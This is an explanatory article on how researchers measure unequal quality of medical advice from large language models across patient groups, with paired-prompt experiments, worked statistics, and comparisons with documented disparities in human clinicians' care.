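# Unequal quality of medical AI advice across patient groups

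## What an unequal answer is and how it is measured

Medical advice from artificial intelligence (AI) is unequal when people with the same medical need get answers that differ in correctness, content or usefulness because of who they seem to be or how they write. The advice comes from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce written replies to written prompts. LLMs underlie health chatbots and many tools that clinicians use. Hundreds of millions of people now ask such chatbots for health advice, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026). Much of the evidence on unequal answers comes from experiments in which researchers give a model two versions of the same medical question and compare the replies.

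Suppose two adults wake with a fever and a cough, and each asks a chatbot what to do at home. A good answer names a drug for the fever and its daily limit, which for paracetamol (acetaminophen) is 4 grams in a healthy adult. It lists trouble breathing as a sign of something worse. It also says when to seek care, such as for a fever above 38.5 °C or symptoms that last more than 48 hours. The first person gets all of this, but the second gets a worse answer. It might give the limit as 6 grams, which is dangerous. It might give the right limit but leave out trouble breathing. Or it might include both but end with "see a doctor if you are worried", which doesn't tell the person when to go.

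### Accuracy, completeness and actionability

A separate measure covers each of those failures. Accuracy is whether what the answer says is medically correct, and the 6-gram limit is an accuracy error. Completeness is whether the answer contains the medical content the question calls for, so leaving out the warning sign makes the answer incomplete. Actionability is whether the answer tells the person concretely what to do next and when to seek care. A quality gap is a difference in any of these measures between the answers given to two groups with the same medical need.

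*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the three measures into a scoring sheet for 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Each measure runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Omissions do not count against accuracy, so a reply of one correct sentence can get the best score for accuracy and a poor one for completeness. To score completeness, the researchers wrote a checklist for each question from a medical guideline. For example, the checklist on folic acid before pregnancy includes the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, the period for taking it (from at least three months before conception through the first trimester), the higher dose of 4 to 5 mg for women at high risk, and why the vitamin matters to the embryo. On actionability, "see a doctor" alone scores 4 or 5, while the rule about 38.5 °C and 48 hours scores 1.

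The measures should be kept separate because an answer can be accurate but less complete, as Xu and colleagues found when people asked in plainer words.

Xu and colleagues do not mark an answer down for short sentences and everyday words, which are often what a reader needs. They mark it down when vague language replaces a threshold, a timeline, a risk or a next step, as when a reply includes the remark that blood sugar varies from person to person instead of the diagnostic cut-off. Yousefi and colleagues make the same distinction with what they call a factual floor, a fixed set of core medical facts that every user should receive whenever they are relevant, while vocabulary, tone and framing can vary. In their audit of advice on quitting smoking, a user who claimed to be a lung specialist and a secret smoker asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, how to quit. The reply included some sympathy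 for the shame that clinicians who smoke can feel, but only two of the seven kinds of fact on the researchers' list.

### Differences that medicine justifies

A difference between answers is warranted when the patient's medical situation justifies it. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades medical evidence for American clinicians, recommends nicotine replacement and the prescription drugs varenicline and bupropion to adults who want to stop smoking, but does not recommend them in pregnancy. A pregnant smoker should therefore get a different answer from a smoker who is not pregnant, and a test that treated every difference as a fault would penalize a model for answering correctly.

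When Yousefi and colleagues asked six commercial models how to quit smoking while pregnant, all six named the prescription drugs in 62 to 90% of replies, about as often as they did for other smokers. Those figures may be partly an artifact of the scoring, which searched the replies for drug names and so counted warnings as well as recommendations. The researchers then repeated the experiment with an added instruction not to recommend the drugs in pregnancy. Five models still named the drugs, but now to advise against them. The automated score for one of these models stayed at 90%, although a manual spot-check found no reply that recommended a drug.

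In the same audit, it is disputed how much of the difference by age is a quality gap. Every model named the prescription drugs less often to users who gave their age as 16 than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of replies to teenagers and 88% of replies to users aged 40 or 68. Some difference may be justified, because US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents and the Task Force does not recommend them at that age. But the Task Force's position is that the evidence is insufficient, which is weaker than a finding of harm, and a 2025 randomized trial found that varenicline with counseling helped 16-to-25-year-olds stop vaping. Yousefi and colleagues add that the guidance does not justify leaving the drugs out, since a reply can name one and explain why it is not the first choice at 16. That seems right, but the 32-to-67-point difference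 cannot count as a quality gap of that size until someone reads the replies and separates those that omit the drugs without comment from those that explain why they don't recommend them.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that helps explain why pregnancy is an easy case and age a hard one. It separates descriptive questions about group differences, which can be answered with facts such as a law or a statistic, from normative ones, which depend on values that the tester has to state. Whether a guideline recommends a drug in pregnancy is descriptive. How much to tell a 16-year-old about a drug that is not approved for her age group is partly normative, so more data alone will not settle it. The paper also reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them assume groups should be treated identically. It proposes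 two scores instead of one, measuring how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should and how well it avoids doing so when it should not. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also treats equal treatment and the recognition of real differences as complementary. Legal definitions of discrimination use their own tests.

Someone has to decide for each question whether the two ideal answers differ. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) included this decision in its scoring. Physicians and health equity experts read pairs of questions that differed in a patient's identity or context, along with answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. They judged whether the ideal answers would differ, whether the actual answers did, and whether they saw bias. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they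 reported more bias in pairs whose actual answers diverged. When they thought the ideal answers differed, the bias they reported had no clear relation to how similar the actual answers were. The equity experts were also more likely than the physicians to think the ideal answers differed. For these reasons, most experiments use only questions where the patient's identity is medically irrelevant.

### How information about the person reaches the model

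A model's answer can depend on who the patient is only if the input contains an identity cue, which is anything that states or suggests the patient's identity. The simplest cue is a plain statement. Yousefi and colleagues put a sentence such as "I'm a 68-year-old retired postal worker" before each question. In a hospital tool, the cue may be in the patient's record. Testoni and Calixto (2026) point out in *Calibrated?* that sexual orientation and religion appear in clinical notes through histories and referrals.

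Chatbots also carry information over from earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory about 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their own records and donated them. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without any detectable request from the user. The entries included health information for 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save such details unprompted. The 35% figure is approximate because an LLM sorted the entries and agreed with human readers about 74% of the time. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a health question that the user sees as a one-time consultation becomes a lasting trait in a profile.

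Memory can make advice better or worse. Because the same advice can be safe for one user and dangerous for another, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scores each reply a second time against what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. If a model's memory includes a user's pregnancy, the model can give the different advice that pregnancy warrants. But outdated memories can make advice unsafe. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for systems with memory, includes the risk that a model reuses old health advice after pregnancy, aging or a new illness has changed what is safe. There is also some evidence that stored profiles change answers they should not affect. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding user profiles to memory changed the performance of 11 out of 15 models, though the task was reasoning about emotions, not medicine.

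Other cues, such as names and topics, are indirect, and the user may not notice giving them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how models associate names with particular cultures and adapt their responses to the background they infer. In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a man discusses clothing design with one of Google's small models, and the model infers that he is a woman. For some groups, such inferences persisted even after users had stated their identity at the start of the conversation.

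A health-literacy signal is wording that suggests how familiar the writer is with medical language. It is a property of the text, so a tired doctor can write a question that signals low health literacy. In one pair of questions from Xu and colleagues, the first asks about age restrictions for the 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine and its mechanism of immune protection, and the second asks what ages can get the "9-type HPV shot" and how it helps protect the body. The language of the question, English or Chinese in their case, is also a cue.

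### The paired-prompt design

Real groups of patients ask about different things, so comparing the answers they receive would confuse the effects of identity with those of illness. Paired prompts avoid this by using two versions of one question that differ only in the feature under test.

The experiment starts with a question whose answer is known, often a vignette, which is a short written description of a patient. Testoni and Calixto drew 2,364 vignettes from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and left out any that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion. They used the unaltered vignette as the reference version and compared the altered versions with it.

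The researchers next make the changed version. Testoni and Calixto inserted a single sentence, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", just before the last sentence of the vignette. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns. It is harder to change the wording of a question without changing its content. One of the plain-language questions in Xu and colleagues refers to a "7-question checklist" for worry and nervous feelings where the technical version names the GAD-7 anxiety scale. A model could answer the plain version less fully because the wording leaves unclear which scale the person means. Two medically trained authors judged the content of every rewrite to be unchanged, but plain wording loses some precision, and the design cannot fully remove that effect.

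The personas used by Yousefi and colleagues are even less closely matched. The 40-year-old expert is a lung specialist, the 68-year-old expert is a retired pharmacist, and their smoking histories differ. The researchers therefore report differences between scenarios and do not claim an effect of age or expertise alone.

Researchers then give both versions to the model under the same settings and score the replies. They check multiple-choice answers against an answer key, while free-text replies need a reader with a checklist.

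The last step is to find the noise level, which is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Running each prompt several times measures this variation. Yousefi and colleagues ran every prompt five times and averaged the results before testing for differences.

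Comparing answers with repeated runs of the same prompt is too weak a check for unequal treatment, because a model can change its answer after almost any edit to the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It changed its answer in 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead. They also revisited an earlier study of 100 vignettes, which had reported that gender and writing style affect models' advice on whether a patient needs care. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the words.

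This is the most serious methodological objection to the experiments in this field, and it applies to any that lack such a control. Yang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their own test. A paraphrase may slightly change the medical meaning, which would set the threshold for detecting a gender effect too high, and 100 vignettes is a small sample. A null result therefore means that the effect of gender is indistinguishable from that of rewording, and a small effect may still exist. Counting changed answers can also miss small effects. In a separate test on short professional biographies, changing the gender to female consistently pushed a model away from "professor" and toward "nurse", but so slightly that the final answer almost never changed.

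### A worked example

What matters for patients is whether the changes run in one direction. The gap in accuracy is the accuracy of the reference version minus the accuracy of the version for the group:

gap = reference accuracy − group accuracy

A positive gap means that the group does worse. Take 1,000 questions, each in two versions, with these invented results:

| | Group version right | Group version wrong | Total |
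|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version right | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Reference version wrong | 50 | 170 | 220 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The reference version scores 78.0% and the group version 75.0%, a gap of 3.0 percentage points. The 870 questions on which both versions did equally well or badly have no bearing on the direction. All the information is in the other 130, which split 80 to 50. If the identity cue made no difference, each of these would be as likely to land on one side as on the other, like tosses of a coin, and the expected split would be 65 to 65. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired right-or-wrong results and the one that Testoni and Calixto used for accuracy, measures how far the split is from even. With b for the 80 and c for the 50:

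(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 130 = 900 / 130 = 6.9

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about nine times in a thousand if the cue had no effect. The standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the number of questions, or 1.14 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.2 points. The true gap could therefore be too small to matter much, or large enough to give a wrong answer to one more patient in every twenty.

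Pairing makes the difference easier to detect. If the two accuracies, 78% and 75%, had come from two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the p-value would have been about 0.11, and the researchers would have reported no significant difference.

If the study had only 200 questions in the same proportions, with 16 right only in the reference version and 10 right only in the other, the gap would still be 3.0 points. But McNemar's statistic would fall to 36/26, or 1.4, the p-value would rise to about 0.24, and the interval would run from about −2 to 8 points. A study of this size would detect a true 3-point gap only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,130 questions. Many vignette experiments are smaller than that, and finding "no significant difference" in a small experiment is weak evidence of equal treatment.

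Answers can also be unstable when the gap is near zero. If the 130 questions had split 65 to 65, the gap would be zero, but the cue or the noise would still have changed the outcome for 130 patients. For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats accuracy and stability across demographic labels as separate measures.

McNemar's test accounts for random noise, since random changes tend to fall equally in both directions. It does not account for the possibility that any extra sentence, whatever its content, makes a model slightly worse. To check for this, Testoni and Calixto also inserted a sentence that described the patient as heterosexual. Compared with the bare vignette, the accuracy of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, fell by 7.2 points with the "homosexual" sentence and by 2.7 points with the "heterosexual" one. The difference between these drops, about 4.6 points, is a better estimate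 of the effect of the identity itself than the full 7.2 points.

Running many tests also raises the risk of false alarms. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real difference, and a researcher who runs twenty independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Studies of this subject involve many tests because they cross several models with several identities and several outcomes. Testoni and Calixto compared eight insertions with the bare question in nine models, which makes 72 tests of accuracy, and chance alone would make three or four of them significant.

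The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of twelve tests, so they required a p-value below about 0.004. The worked example's p-value of 0.009 would not have met that threshold. Five of the 120 tests in their re-analysis passed, all for expressive language in the smaller of two models and none for gender. Xu and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among a study's significant findings.

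### Who scores the answers

Free-text answers are closer than multiple-choice answers to what patients receive, but there are far too many for doctors to read. Xu and colleagues collected 43,200 from their five main models and, like many researchers, used an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores other models' answers.

A judge needs to be checked against human raters, usually with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and 0.6 is a common minimum for human raters. Xu and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores on 230 answers and got values of 0.77 to 0.82 on a version of kappa for graded scales. Two medically trained authors, rather than the judge, assessed accuracy on the same sample. Testoni and Calixto's judge only had to decide whether a free-text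 answer matched the exam key. They had an intensive care clinician check its decisions, and they report a kappa of 0.78.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report much worse figures in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*. They generated questions from simulated mental health patients, varying the patient's race, gender and writing style, and collected 29,256 answers from three models. LLM judges then gave three evaluations of each answer, deciding whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinic or emergency room, or to get a test or see a specialist. The judges also checked for false statements and omissions.

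The average kappa between judges was 0.118. One judge, a version of Meta's Llama, marked nearly every answer as advising both home care and a visit. On tests and specialists, Llama and another judge, Olmo, agreed on 97.6% of answers, which would have looked very reliable if published alone. Their kappa was still zero, because both marked no almost every time and did not agree on the few answers that got a yes.

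The choice of judge could even reverse a finding. When Olmo judged one set of answers, patients who wrote at an eighth-grade level with few details appeared to get advice to visit a clinic more often than patients who wrote at the same level with careful detail. When a third judge, Qwen, judged the same answers, they appeared to get it less often. Both differences were statistically significant. Significance tests cannot detect this problem because a p-value accounts for chance variation in the sample, not for bias in the judge. The results for race and gender are less clear. The paper's abstract mentions significant differences for particular pairs of answering model and judge, but the detailed results show none in the treatment advice.

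It is unclear how far this discredits LLM judges in general. The judges were small open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, well below the strongest models of the time, and no clinician had scored the answers, so nobody can tell which judge was right about the clinic visits. Liu and colleagues also discarded answers that were too similar to others in the same set, which removed many cases where identity made no difference. Their judges were given the patient's question along with the answer, so the patient's writing style could have affected their judgments directly. The contrast with Xu and colleagues suggests that the task matters as well as the model. Xu and colleagues gave their judge a checklist of required content for each question, while the judges of Liu and colleagues had to find "anything missing" without one.

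Human raters struggle with open-ended instructions too. In the study by Pfohl and colleagues, agreement between raters on whether an answer was biased ranged from modest to poor, depending on the statistic. One answer repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also failed to flag answers that recommended an older kidney function formula that adjusts for race, although newer recommended formulas have dropped that adjustment. Liu and colleagues advise researchers to use several judges and to publish how well they agree. If only one judge has scored the answers and nobody has checked its scores against clinicians' scores, a gap in completeness or actionability may be due to how the judge scores.

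## Unequal information from human clinicians

An AI system that gives some patients worse answers may still treat patients more equally than clinicians do, so clinicians' record is the baseline for judging it. *Unequal Treatment* (2003), which Congress requested from the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the care that racial and ethnic minorities receive and concluded that race and ethnicity predict the quality of a patient's care even after accounting for socioeconomic differences and access to care.

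### Gaps that remain after access and insurance

The National Academies committee counted a difference as a disparity only if access, clinical need, patients' preferences and the appropriateness of the treatment did not explain it. Adjusting for socioeconomic factors shrank the differences considerably and in a few cases removed them, but most studies still found a gap. Black patients were less likely than White patients with similar insurance, income, age and symptoms to have bypass surgery or a kidney transplant. They were more likely to have some operations that patients hope to avoid. Among people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, the amputation rate was 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Minority patients refused recommended treatment slightly more often, but not often enough to explain the gaps.

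The committee recognized a patient's preference only if the patient fully and accurately understood the options. If a patient declines surgery because her doctor explained it badly, her refusal may be part of the disparity.

The causes of these gaps are less certain than the gaps themselves. The committee found evidence that prejudice, stereotypes and clinical uncertainty can all contribute. Even without ill will, a doctor who finds a patient's account hard to interpret relies more on expectations about people of that age, sex or race, so the treatment fits the individual less well. But there was little direct research on how race influences doctors' decisions, and the committee relied partly on theory. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution accepts that Black and White patients get some procedures at different rates, but argues that nobody has convincingly traced the differences to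 bias. California Healthline's *Doctor’s Race Unrelated to Disparities in Cardiac Care* reports that Yale researchers found Black heart attack patients on Medicare had fewer cardiac catheterizations whatever the race of their doctors. That counts against simple hostility from White doctors as the cause, but stereotypes shared by doctors of all races could still explain the difference.

Two decades later, the National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024) concluded that the country had made little progress. Some gaps had narrowed at times for some groups, and expanding Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had improved access to care. But the committee found no sustained narrowing across minority groups.

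### How much clinicians explain

Most of that evidence concerns procedures and drugs, while a chatbot mainly supplies information. The closest human comparison comes from recorded consultations, in which researchers classify what the doctor and the patient say. *The social gradient in doctor-patient communication* (Verlinde, De Laender and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 20 papers on patients' income, education or occupation, many of them based on recordings, and concluded that patients of lower social class got less information about diagnosis and treatment and had less say in decisions. In a study of 79 videotaped consultations, patients of higher class got more explanations even when they had not asked for any. In another study, which audiotaped 140 patients, doctors explained prescriptions more fully to people with a university education and gave more emotional support to people with less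 schooling.

The review gives no overall size for the gap because the studies measured communication in too many different ways to pool. Some results also show the opposite. In a telephone survey of 752 people with diabetes, those with less education rated their doctors' communication higher. They may have expected less, or their doctors may have taken extra time with them. A study that directly observed 2,538 primary care patients suggests that ratings can mislead. Doctors spent less time on less educated patients' questions and gave them fewer screening tests, yet these patients were as satisfied as the others. Patients often cannot tell what a doctor has left out, and chatbot users have the same difficulty.

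One study in the review examined whether 5,978 patients had discussed cancer screening with their doctors, and separated differences between doctors from differences among patients of the same doctor. Patients on low incomes had fewer of these discussions mainly because they saw different doctors, while patients with little education had fewer than better-educated patients of the same doctor. The education gap is the closer parallel to a chatbot, because the same chatbot serves all of its users.

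Results for race are similar. *The Effects of Race and Racial Concordance on Patient-Physician Communication* (Shen, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 40 US studies. Black patients consistently got less information than White patients and participated less in decisions, although results for satisfaction and length of visit were mixed. In recordings of 108 primary care patients, doctors made an average of 4.3 statements about depression in visits with Black patients and 13.4 in visits with White patients. The number of biomedical statements did not differ. The only study of communication quality in HIV care found better communication with Black patients.

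*Racial differences in doctors' information-giving and patients' participation* (Gordon, Street and colleagues, 2006) offers a possible explanation for why doctors give Black patients less information. The researchers analyzed audiotapes of 137 patients at a large veterans' hospital who had suspicious or cancerous lung masses and were hearing their first treatment recommendations. Doctors gave Black patients and their companions an average of 49.3 statements of information, compared with 87.3 for White patients and their companions. But Black patients and their companions also made fewer comments and queries, with a combined average of 21.4 compared with 37.2. Doctors therefore gave both groups about 2.3 statements for each comment or question. After the researchers adjusted for participation and other factors, race no longer predicted how much information doctors gave.

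Adjusting for participation does not make the gap harmless, because the Black patients still heard little more than half as much about a possible cancer. Other recordings show that patients participate more when the doctor invites them to, so the adjustment can hide some of the doctor's own effect. The same problem arises with chatbots, whose answers also depend on how much and how precisely a person asks.

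Surveys cover far more patients but depend on what people remember. *Ethnic variation in cancer patients' ratings of information provision* (Trenchard, Mc Grath-Lone and Ward, 2016) analyzed responses from 68,737 cancer patients in England. Asian patients had 22% lower odds than White patients of reporting that they had received an understandable explanation of side effects. In a US survey of about 1,240 adults, Black and Hispanic respondents reported hearing less about the reasons for a treatment, though 93% of all respondents said their doctors had discussed reasons (Boston University, *Racial Differences Found in Doctor-Patient Treatment Decision-Making*, 2015).

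Language can keep people from seeing a doctor. As many as one in five Spanish-speaking Latinos in the United States reported not seeking care because of language barriers, according to the 2003 National Academies review. Those who do see a doctor may depend on relatives to interpret. *Experience in Accessing Healthcare in Ethnic Minority Patients with Chronic Respiratory Diseases* describes patients who needed their children's help to understand what the doctor said. These findings show that a language barrier exists, but they do not measure how much less doctors explain to the patients who face it.

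Systematic reviews link low health literacy with more hospital admissions and emergency visits, less screening and vaccination, and higher mortality among older people. Poverty and illness often accompany low health literacy and may explain part of this association. Poor communication may also contribute, since patients commonly forget or misunderstand 40 to 80% of what doctors tell them, according to *Effects of Physicians’ Information Giving on Patient Outcomes*. In interviews for *How socioeconomically disadvantaged people access, understand, appraise, and apply health information*, patients who had learned too little from their doctors usually turned to the internet.

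### An experiment on cardiac referral

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) used actors to separate the effect of a patient's identity from that of the illness. The researchers recruited 720 doctors at two national meetings of primary care physicians, without telling them that the study was mainly about race and sex. Each doctor watched one recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain, then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

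Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, followed the same scripts and made the same hand movements. The researchers also varied the type of chest pain, the patient's risk factors and the result of a stress test, which made 144 versions. They showed each version to five doctors. A model can answer both versions of a paired prompt, but a doctor who saw the same script twice would probably guess the experiment's purpose, so the researchers compared different groups of doctors.

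The doctors referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients. The percentages for men and women happened to be the same, 90.6% and 84.7%. Schulman and colleagues reported each difference as an odds ratio of 0.6, and much of the press took this to mean "40% less likely". But odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds of referral were 9.6 (0.906 / 0.094) for White patients and 5.5 (0.847 / 0.153) for Black patients, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.6. The probabilities were 90.6% and 84.7%, a ratio of 0.93, so Black patients were about 7% less likely to get a referral. The two ratios are close when an event is rare, but here the doctors referred most patients in both groups. The 22% lower odds in the English cancer survey should not be read as a 22% lower probability either.

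Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published this criticism five months later, as Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) describes. They also pointed out that the doctors had referred 91% of White men, White women and Black men, but 78% of Black women, so reporting the results for Black patients as a whole and women as a whole was misleading. They added that catheterization is not always the best care. The journal's editors took responsibility for the media's misinterpretation and agreed that the article had overstated the evidence of racism and sexism, according to California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated*.

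The corrected difference for Black women is still 13 percentage points, which is large for patients with identical scripts, but it is less certain than the headline figures suggested. The test of whether race and sex combine in this way gave a p-value of 0.06, and only two actresses played the Black women, so something particular to them could have affected the result. However, Schulman and colleagues asked the doctors to rate each patient's personality, and adjusting for those ratings did not change the main results. The doctors ordered stress tests for a larger share of Black patients (97.8%) than White patients (93.3%), so they did not recommend less of everything to Black patients.

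### False beliefs about pain

In a study of one emergency department, doctors gave painkillers to 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients with broken limbs, although the two groups reported similar pain. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) cited that study in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* and tested whether false beliefs about biology could help explain such gaps. They recruited 418 medical students and residents and analyzed the answers of 222 who were White, born in the United States and native English speakers.

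Each participant read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug for it. The researchers counted a narcotic as the accurate choice because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one. Participants also judged 15 statements, 11 of them false, about biological differences between Black and White people.

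Half of the participants rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true, though the average participant accepted only about 12% of the false statements. The most widely accepted was that Black people have thicker skin, which 42% of second-year students and 25% of residents accepted. The same myth appeared in one of the chatbot answers that Pfohl and colleagues showed to their raters.

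The researchers found no overall racial gap in pain ratings or treatment, but a gap appeared when they took participants' beliefs into account. Participants with one standard deviation more false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and were 15 percentage points less likely to choose the accurate treatment for the Black patient. Participants with fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and treated both patients about equally well.

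The experiment varied the patient's race but not the participants' beliefs, so the beliefs may be a sign of something else, such as weaker training. The strength of the treatment result also depends on the statistical model, with a p-value of 0.018 in the main analysis but 0.061 and 0.054 in two models designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Participants with more false beliefs differed mainly in rating the White patient's pain higher, which Hoffman and colleagues suggest may reflect sympathy for their own group more than disregard for the other.

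### Race-adjusted formulas

Medicine has also built race into standard calculations. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex, so the developers added a multiplier for Black patients. A common explanation for the difference was that Black people have more muscle. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. If a White patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level got 20.9. American patients could start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier could delay a Black patient's transplant.

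Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle mass, and that one number cannot fit everyone a clinic records as Black. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. On average, the new formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others.

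Lung tests compare the air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. American laboratories commonly lowered the expected amount by 10 to 15% for Black patients, because surveys had found smaller average lung volumes in Black people. A Black patient therefore had to lose more lung function before the result counted as abnormal. But the surveys could not separate inherited differences from the effects of poverty, polluted air and childhood illness, so the adjustment risked treating preventable damage as normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that do not depend on race.

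Older textbooks and papers still contain the withdrawn formulas, and audits have found that models trained on such texts can repeat the formulas as current medicine. The answer would be wrong whoever asked, but it would mainly harm Black patients.

### Comparing AI with clinicians

To learn whether the gap between patient groups is smaller, equal or larger with an AI system than with clinicians, researchers need to give both the same cases and score them the same way. A 13-point difference in cardiac referrals cannot be compared with a 3-point difference in exam accuracy. Few studies of AI make this direct comparison, although one gave physicians and models the same altered patient texts.

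Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated Hoffman and colleagues' test with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. They gave the models the age, sex and year of training of each of the original 222 trainees, and compared the models' answers with the trainees'. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, twice the trainees' 12%. GPT-4 accepted 9%, which was not significantly different from the trainees.

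Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race or between the models and the trainees. Across the whole data set, false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients, and Deb and Rodman found no significant difference in this association between humans and models. For GPT-4, however, the odds ratio for that comparison had a 95% interval from almost 0 to more than 1,300, so a large difference in either direction remains possible. The human baseline is also limited to White students and residents and includes no experienced doctors.

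## Experiments that change the patient's stated identity in a clinical case

Schulman and colleagues used eight actors to show doctors the same chest pain in patients of different race, sex and age. To test a language model, researchers only have to change a label such as "Black", "low-income" or "unhoused" in a vignette, keep the clinical facts the same, and record whether the recommendation changes.

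### The largest experiment

*Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai, the researchers' medical school in New York, describes the design in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The researchers took 1,000 emergency department cases, combined each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and gave every version to nine LLMs. The models decided on triage (how urgently the patient needs care), diagnostic tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. They produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case.

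The study tested nine proprietary and open models. One was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since replaced several times, so the results come from models about two years old.

The models recommended advanced scans, such as computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further testing for those with a low income. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from a University of California group that works on diagnosis, reports that the models were also much more likely to send patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, even when these were not clinically necessary.

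The most quoted figure is that the models recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often "than clinically indicated", as the trade publication TechTarget reports. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes the same figure as a comparison with other groups of patients. TechTarget's version means that the models exceeded a medical standard, not just that they treated groups differently. It is more likely to be right, since UCSF CODEX also reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The ratio alone does not show how many patients are affected, since six times a rate of 1% is 6%, while six times 10% is 60%.

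It is also unclear how often the labels changed the models' decisions. Mount Sinai says this happened "occasionally", while UCSF CODEX says "often". With 1.7 million outputs, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues object that models change their answers after almost any edit, but this objection is weaker here than in many smaller experiments. The high-income and low-income versions both contain an added label, so the effect of extra words should largely cancel out. Random instability is also unlikely to produce more scans for high-income patients across a thousand cases.

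### What a changed recommendation can show

If a model's recommendation changes when only the patient's stated identity changes, the model is sensitive to identity. To tell whether one group got worse advice, researchers also need to know what the right advice was. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients need a scan, and a model orders 50 scans for the high-income versions of the cases and 40 for the low-income versions, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the 40 scans go to the patients who need them, the low-income versions get perfect advice and at least ten high-income patients get a needless scan. If ten of the 40 scans go to patients who don't need one, ten low-income patients who do need a scan go without.

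When a model treats Black patients as more urgent, it could be avoiding an error that it makes with other patients or making a new one. Under-triage, which is advice to seek care with too little urgency, can be fatal. Over-triage, which is advice to seek care with too much urgency, can lead to unnecessary procedures, bills and worry.

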